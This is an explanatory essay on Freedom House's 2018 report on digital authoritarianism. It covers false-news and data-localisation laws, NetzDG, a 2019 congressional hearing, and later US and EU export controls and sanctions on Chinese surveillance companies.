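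- **Kenya.** The suspension that bloggers had won lasted until February 2020, when the High Court upheld the false-news provisions. The bloggers appealed.

### Germany's law on social media

Shahbaz also criticised a law in a democracy, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which came into force in October 2017 and applied to social media platforms with more than two million users in the country. Platforms that failed to remove "obviously illegal content" risked fines of up to €50 million. He objected mainly that private companies had to decide what was illegal, without court approval or due process for the users affected. He expected more mistakes if the whole European Union adopted similar rules.

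His description needs two corrections. He wrote that platforms had to "monitor" content, but their duty to remove a post arose when someone complained about it. The law also enforced offences already in the criminal code, such as incitement to hatred and defamation, rather than making false news illegal. It covered a false statement only if the statement was also one of those offences, whereas in Egypt or Cambodia an official could treat the falsehood itself as the offence.

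The objection about incentives still holds after both corrections. A company risks a large fine for leaving up an illegal post, but usually nothing worse than an annoyed user for deleting a legal one. Vesteinsson made the same point about Vietnam's deadlines eight years later. However, German users could sue a platform in independent courts, and the government did not pick out individual critics for removal. In 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives users ways to contest a platform's decision, replaced most of NetzDG.

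### Storing data at home

Shahbaz listed China, Russia, Vietnam, Nigeria and Pakistan as already requiring companies to store citizens' data locally, though Vietnam's law would not take effect until January 2019. India had proposed similar rules on privacy grounds.

Local storage makes surveillance easier because officials can use domestic law to get the data. If a company keeps its servers and staff abroad, the police have to ask for its cooperation or go through a foreign government, and either can refuse. If the servers are in the country, officials can seize them or order the company to hand over the data. Requiring a local office puts more pressure on the company because officials can hold its employees responsible.

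Storing data at home does much less to stop hackers. As Shahbaz put it, they do not care whether Indians' data is "located in Bangalore or Boston". For example, the Indian government already kept Aadhaar, the national biometric database, in India, but in 2018 researchers found several breaches that left 1.1 billion people vulnerable to identity theft.

The strongest argument for local storage is that it can help criminal investigations. Police looking into fraud or a kidnapping may need account records quickly, and a foreign company may take weeks to answer. The Vietnamese ministry made this argument, and the problem is real. Whether local storage is an acceptable solution depends on who can demand the data and who reviews those demands. Nguyen and colleagues recount that in 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee asked whether people could go to court to challenge decisions made under Vietnam's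 law.

A government might also require local storage to protect its citizens from American surveillance, since US law allows the collection of foreigners' communications. This protection is only partial, because under the CLOUD Act of March 2018, American authorities can require a US company to hand over data it controls wherever the server is. A third motive is to bring business to local technology companies.

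Russia has demanded that companies store users' messages and help the state read them. From July 2018 it required telecoms firms and other companies to keep the content of users' communications for up to six months and to give the FSB, its security service, access. Stored messages are of little use to the FSB if it cannot decrypt them, and Russia blocked the messaging app Telegram in April 2018 for refusing to help it do so. Telegram kept evading the block, and the regulator went on to block at least 18 million internet addresses, which also took down news sites and airline ticketing systems.

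India eventually chose a milder rule than the one Shahbaz worried about. A 2018 draft would have required companies to keep a copy of most personal data in India. The data protection act of 2023 dropped this requirement and lets companies send data abroad except to countries that the government restricts. But rules issued in November 2025 still allow the government to specify data that the largest companies must keep in India, and the central bank has required local storage of payment data since 2018. The act lets the government exempt its own agencies, so it offers Indians little protection against state surveillance.

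### New surveillance laws

Shahbaz separately counted 18 countries that had passed laws or directives since June 2017 to increase state surveillance. This is a different group from the 18 countries with Chinese AI surveillance. Not all of them required data to be stored locally. A law could also count if, for instance, it let intelligence agencies intercept more messages or made companies keep records for longer.

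Several of the examples in this part of the essay are democracies. France, Germany, Hungary and the United Kingdom had widened their intelligence services' powers to fight terrorism, often reducing judicial oversight. Italy passed a law in November 2017 that made telecoms operators keep phone and internet records for up to six years, although the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that such rules disproportionately violated privacy. Australia was considering a bill that could force companies to build ways around their own encryption, and its parliament passed a version in December 2018. Shahbaz did not suggest that any of these governments had learned these measures from China.

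## The report in the debate over technology exports

Freedom House wanted democracies to use sanctions and trade law against repressive surveillance. Governments later did some of what it asked, though mostly for other reasons. The bill that would have restricted American companies never became law.

### What Freedom House asked for

Shahbaz urged governments to freeze the assets of foreign technology companies involved in human rights abuses, such as those that knowingly supply surveillance systems for crackdowns in places like Xinjiang. The Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in that region. The United States could freeze such assets under the Global Magnitsky Act of 2016, which lets the president sanction foreigners responsible for serious abuses. Americans may not do business with anyone sanctioned, and foreign banks often drop these customers too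 because they fear losing access to dollars. A 2017 executive order extended the sanctions to anyone who gives technological support to an abuse, so a camera maker could be sanctioned even if it had detained nobody itself. The act does not apply to purely American companies.

Freedom House wanted the Global Online Freedom Act (GOFA) reintroduced, after supporters had put it before every Congress from 2006 to 2014 without success. Under the bill, the Secretary of State would list countries that restrict the internet. Exporters could not sell those countries anything usable for censorship or surveillance, and internet companies operating there would have to explain each year how they protected human rights. The difficulty is deciding which goods to ban. Police run their databases on ordinary servers and software, so a ban on everything usable for surveillance would stop a lot of normal trade,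 while a ban on only specialised equipment would miss much of what the police buy.

Shahbaz also suggested tighter import and export controls, but gave no details. Import controls keep Chinese equipment out of the country that adopts them, and export controls keep that country's own technology from foreign buyers. Neither directly stops a Chinese company from selling Chinese-made cameras to a third country, the trade Freedom House had found in 18 countries. Sanctions come closer to stopping such sales, because they can cut the seller off from its bank and foreign partners.

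"The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism" recommended that national AI strategies include public assessments of how planned research might affect privacy, free expression and other rights. Shahbaz wanted companies to do the same before entering a new market, and to stay out of countries where they knew they would have to violate human rights. He pointed to Google, where about 1,400 employees had called for more openness about plans for a censored search service in China.

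### First reactions

Some headlines claimed more than Freedom House had shown. CNN described China in a headline as "exporting the Great Firewall", its national system for blocking foreign websites, and Reuters wrote that China was exporting "its restrictive internet policies to dozens of countries". Freedom House had not counted exports of filtering systems, and countries whose representatives attended Chinese seminars had not necessarily adopted China's policies.

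Freedom House encouraged this reading. In a statement that Lever quoted for AFP, its president, Michael Abramowitz, said China "is exporting its model of censorship and surveillance". Abramowitz and Chertoff, the chairman, also wrote a Washington Post article headlined "The global threat of China's digital authoritarianism". The headline leaves out the parts of the essay on false-news laws and data storage, where the link to China is weak or absent. News reports carried some of the criticism of the United States. According to The World, senior Freedom House officials were dismayed that the country under President Trump had emboldened attacks on the media and limited net neutrality.

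On the day of publication, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang called the accusations "unprofessional and irresponsible" and said they had "ulterior motives". He asked governments, businesses, think tanks and the media to take a "constructive attitude" to cyberspace. Freedom House's American funding makes the remark about motives understandable, but China could have challenged the report's counts directly by naming a listed country that had never bought the cameras or attended a seminar.

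### The report in Congress

On 16 May 2019 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on almost exactly the report's subject, but nobody cites the report in the transcript, *China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2019). Freedom House comes up only when the chairman, Adam Schiff, introduces a witness who used to work there. By contrast, members of Congress had used the previous edition's rankings at a hearing in April 2018.

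That witness was Christopher Walker of the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds to support democracy abroad. In *China's Foreign Influence and Sharp Power Strategy*, Walker (2019) cites an October 2017 Freedom House blog post about East African states adopting "China's playbook" on internet censorship. Freedom House was therefore making its claim about East Africa a year before the 2018 report.

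Schiff (2019) took his evidence on exports from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. He said in his prepared statement that Huawei had installed "safe cities", which combine cameras, face and licence-plate recognition and police control rooms, in at least 46 countries. Samantha Hoffman, who helped write the ASPI study, was a witness at the same hearing. When another member repeated the figure as 46 nations, she replied that ASPI had tracked 46 smart cities. Her written testimony, *China’s Tech-Enhanced Authoritarianism* (Hoffman, 2019), gives a different count of 75 projects, most of them involving Huawei. Within weeks of the study's publication, its count of cities was being cited as a count of countries. Freedom House's counts do not show scale either, and can easily be misread in a similar way.

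The phrase "digital authoritarianism" remained popular in Washington. In July 2020 the U.S. Senate published *The New Big Brother*, a report by the Democratic staff of its Foreign Relations Committee. The report's first chapter is about "Building the Model for Digital Authoritarianism Inside China". In testimony to Congress in May 2023, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described China as "pioneering a new brand of digital authoritarianism at home and abroad". Freedom House did not necessarily influence either text, since politicians were using the phrase before its report came out.

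### Does China mean to export its model?

At the 2019 hearing, Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, challenged a central idea of the Freedom House report without mentioning the report itself. Shahbaz had written that Beijing was building a network of countries that would follow its lead on internet policy. His evidence of Beijing's intent included an October 2017 speech in which Xi Jinping offered China's system of government as "a new option" for countries that want to develop quickly and stay independent.

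Weiss (2019) argued that such fears misread China's aims. In her view, the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to protect its own power, and it has not tried to export revolution or topple democracies since Mao's time. Weiss accepted that China's heavy investment in surveillance had made it cheaper for other authoritarian governments to watch their citizens. But she thought China's main motive for selling the technology was economic, and that its spread did not prove that China planned to remake other governments in its own image.

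Her main example was Ecuador, which had installed a surveillance system with China's help. Many Ecuadorians complained that it did little against crime because too few people were watching the footage. The government that took office in 2017 inherited the system and promised to reverse some of its predecessor's autocratic policies. It began investigating abuses of the system and invited the New York Times to look at its records.

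Weiss thought American policy should depend on whether China really wanted to destroy democracy and spread authoritarianism. If it did, she said, containing it might be right. If not, opposing Chinese influence everywhere would damage the American economy and might turn China into the enemy that Washington feared. She wanted the United States to confront China over specific violations, and considered Xinjiang far more urgent than technology exports. She also criticised Trump's executive order on foreign telecoms equipment, signed the day before, as potentially too broad and lacking a clear decision process.

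The other witnesses gave three different answers:

- Hoffman argued that the party's idea of security does not stop at China's borders. Chinese law requires companies and citizens to help the intelligence services and keep that help secret, so an ordinary sale could become useful to the party later. She admitted, however, that nobody had a good answer to how far foreign projects would increase its power to coerce people.
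- Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst, disagreed that staying in power is the party's main goal. He saw the party as a means of making China a great power, with a say in how international relations work.
- Walker said that China's intentions were not the main issue. Ecuador's previous government had taken a Chinese loan for the system without any meaningful public debate, and people could only begin to discuss the consequences once it was in place.

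Walker's answer is the strongest because it does not depend on guessing what Chinese leaders want. A secret surveillance contract can harm a country even if the seller only wants money. Walker added that the technology could tip the balance in a country that might become either more or less democratic. That fits Freedom House's table, where the largest group of buyers was rated Partly Free.

But Walker's answer is not evidence that trade restrictions would help. Ecuador's own government kept the public out, and an American export rule would not have opened the contract to debate. Weiss could have agreed with most of Walker's remedy, which was to help journalists, civil society and officials in the buying countries understand such deals.

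A disagreement between Mattis and Weiss is more relevant to the training seminars. Mattis told the committee about two South Sudanese brothers. Peter Biar Ajak, who had studied in the United States, blamed South Sudan's civil war on the lack of a free press and civil society. His brother, who had studied in China, thought the government and police were too weak. By the time Mattis testified, Ajak was a political prisoner and his brother had joined the government.

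Weiss replied that the brothers might have chosen their countries of study because of views they already held. She similarly asked whether governments might have learned from Russia if China had not been there, or were already moving toward similar policies. Vietnam fits the last possibility, since it was planning a cybersecurity law before its officials were trained.

### What governments did

In August 2018, before the report appeared, a US defence law banned government agencies and their contractors from using certain products from Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese companies, including Hikvision. The ban, which Shahbaz mentioned in the essay, was meant to protect the United States from spying. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, had warned against letting companies "beholden to foreign governments" gain power inside American networks. Also in August, Senator Rubio, Representative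 Smith and other members of Congress asked the Trump administration for Magnitsky sanctions over Xinjiang, and named the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua as possible targets.

| Measure | Date | Main stated ground | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US procurement ban | August 2018 | National security | Purchases by US agencies and contractors |
| Entity List: Hikvision and Yitu | October 2019 | Repression in Xinjiang | Sales of US technology to the two companies |
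| Entity List: CloudWalk | June 2020 | Surveillance in Xinjiang | Sales of US technology to CloudWalk |
| EU dual-use regulation | In force September 2021 | Security and human rights | Exports from the EU, including some surveillance tools |
| Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative | December 2021 | Repressive use of technology | Nothing directly, since it is voluntary |

Shahbaz had named Yitu, Hikvision and CloudWalk as suppliers of AI surveillance, and within 20 months the US Commerce Department had put all three on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to sell goods, software or technology to a listed organisation, as do foreign companies reselling American products to it. Hoffman had asked for this kind of listing in May 2019, whereas Freedom House had asked for export controls only in general terms. The department cited the companies' role in Xinjiang, not their sales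 abroad. A listing can cut a company off from American chips, but it doesn't stop the company from selling cameras to other countries, such as Zimbabwe.

The US Treasury addressed Freedom House's concern more directly in December 2021, when it cited the Zimbabwe deal in its action against CloudWalk. It barred Americans from investing in the company's securities but did not freeze its assets. In July 2020, the Treasury had imposed Magnitsky sanctions on Xinjiang's police and senior officials, including the region's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, but not on the companies that equipped them. At the 2019 hearing, Weiss said that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of such sanctions because of its trade talks with China.

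The EU's regulation is better suited to the problem because it lets national authorities require a licence for a surveillance tool that is not on the EU's control list if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities. The rule covers tools specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecoms systems, so it does not automatically cover facial recognition. The European Commission proposed the reform in 2016, two years before the Freedom House report.

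The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative at a democracy summit, with support from Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In 2023 a larger group of governments endorsed a code of conduct, promising to consider human rights when they decide on export licences. The code is not binding, and each government still makes its own decisions.

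GOFA fared worst. None of the next three Congresses, which sat from 2019 to the start of 2025, passed it.

Nothing in the stated reasons for these measures indicates that Freedom House prompted any of them. It was one of many groups calling for action as evidence of mass detention in Xinjiang grew. That evidence explains the American listings better than a table of Chinese exports does.

### American technology in Chinese surveillance

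Near the end of the House Intelligence Committee's 2019 hearing, Representative Denny Heck asked whether American companies were helping build smart cities. Hoffman said they were helping materially, but she declined to name any because she thought the problem was systemic. Weiss asked which American companies had helped build the surveillance system that China was now exporting.

The question was not new. In her written testimony, Hoffman cited a 2001 study by Greg Walton on corporations' role in the Golden Shield, a project to connect China's police databases. Walton wrote that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to combine a huge database with cameras, face and speech recognition, and credit records. According to Hoffman, critics often dismissed this as science fiction.

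In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation based on leaked documents, procurement records and interviews. It found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. IBM, for example, had worked with a Chinese defence contractor in 2009 on plans for a national policing system, and a former IBM partner later sold software to the police in Xinjiang. Most of the companies that replied said they had followed American export rules. They may well have, because the rules Congress adopted after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 restricted police equipment but not most ordinary computers and software. AP reported in October that administrations of both parties had allowed such sales and sometimes helped to arrange them.

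These findings weaken the idea that China invented digital authoritarianism and then sold it to the world. Freedom House's table did not show where Chinese companies got their components and software. But Freedom House did tell Western companies not to provide surveillance equipment that buyers were likely to misuse, and GOFA would have backed this up with an export ban. Governments used the tools that work against Chinese companies but not GOFA, which was written mainly for American sellers. Even GOFA would have come too late for the sales of the 2000s, unless Congress had passed it when its supporters first introduced it.

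The Entity List has become part of the bargaining over trade. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations, which would have made it harder for a company such as Hikvision to buy through a subsidiary. In November it suspended the new rule for a year under a trade truce with China. That month a Democratic minority report from the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that China's repression was spreading worldwide. It also accused Trump of failing to respond with enough urgency, according to Cooper (2025), in *Fear or Freedom*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led work on the minority report, had sat on the committee that heard Weiss and Walker in 2019.

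The United States now also promotes its own AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips and data systems to models and applications. The aim was to spread American technology and standards and make other countries less dependent on U.S. rivals. Companies that want support must follow export controls, but the order does not require the public human rights assessment that Freedom House had recommended for national AI plans.

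In November 2025 the department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both of which Freedom House had rated Not Free in 2018. The approvals came with security conditions meant mainly to keep the technology from China. Data-centre chips are not surveillance equipment in themselves, but they can run software that analyses camera footage or private messages as easily as they can run a chatbot. If export controls are meant to protect people from their own governments, officials have as much reason to ask how these buyers will use American chips as how Zimbabwe will use Chinese cameras.
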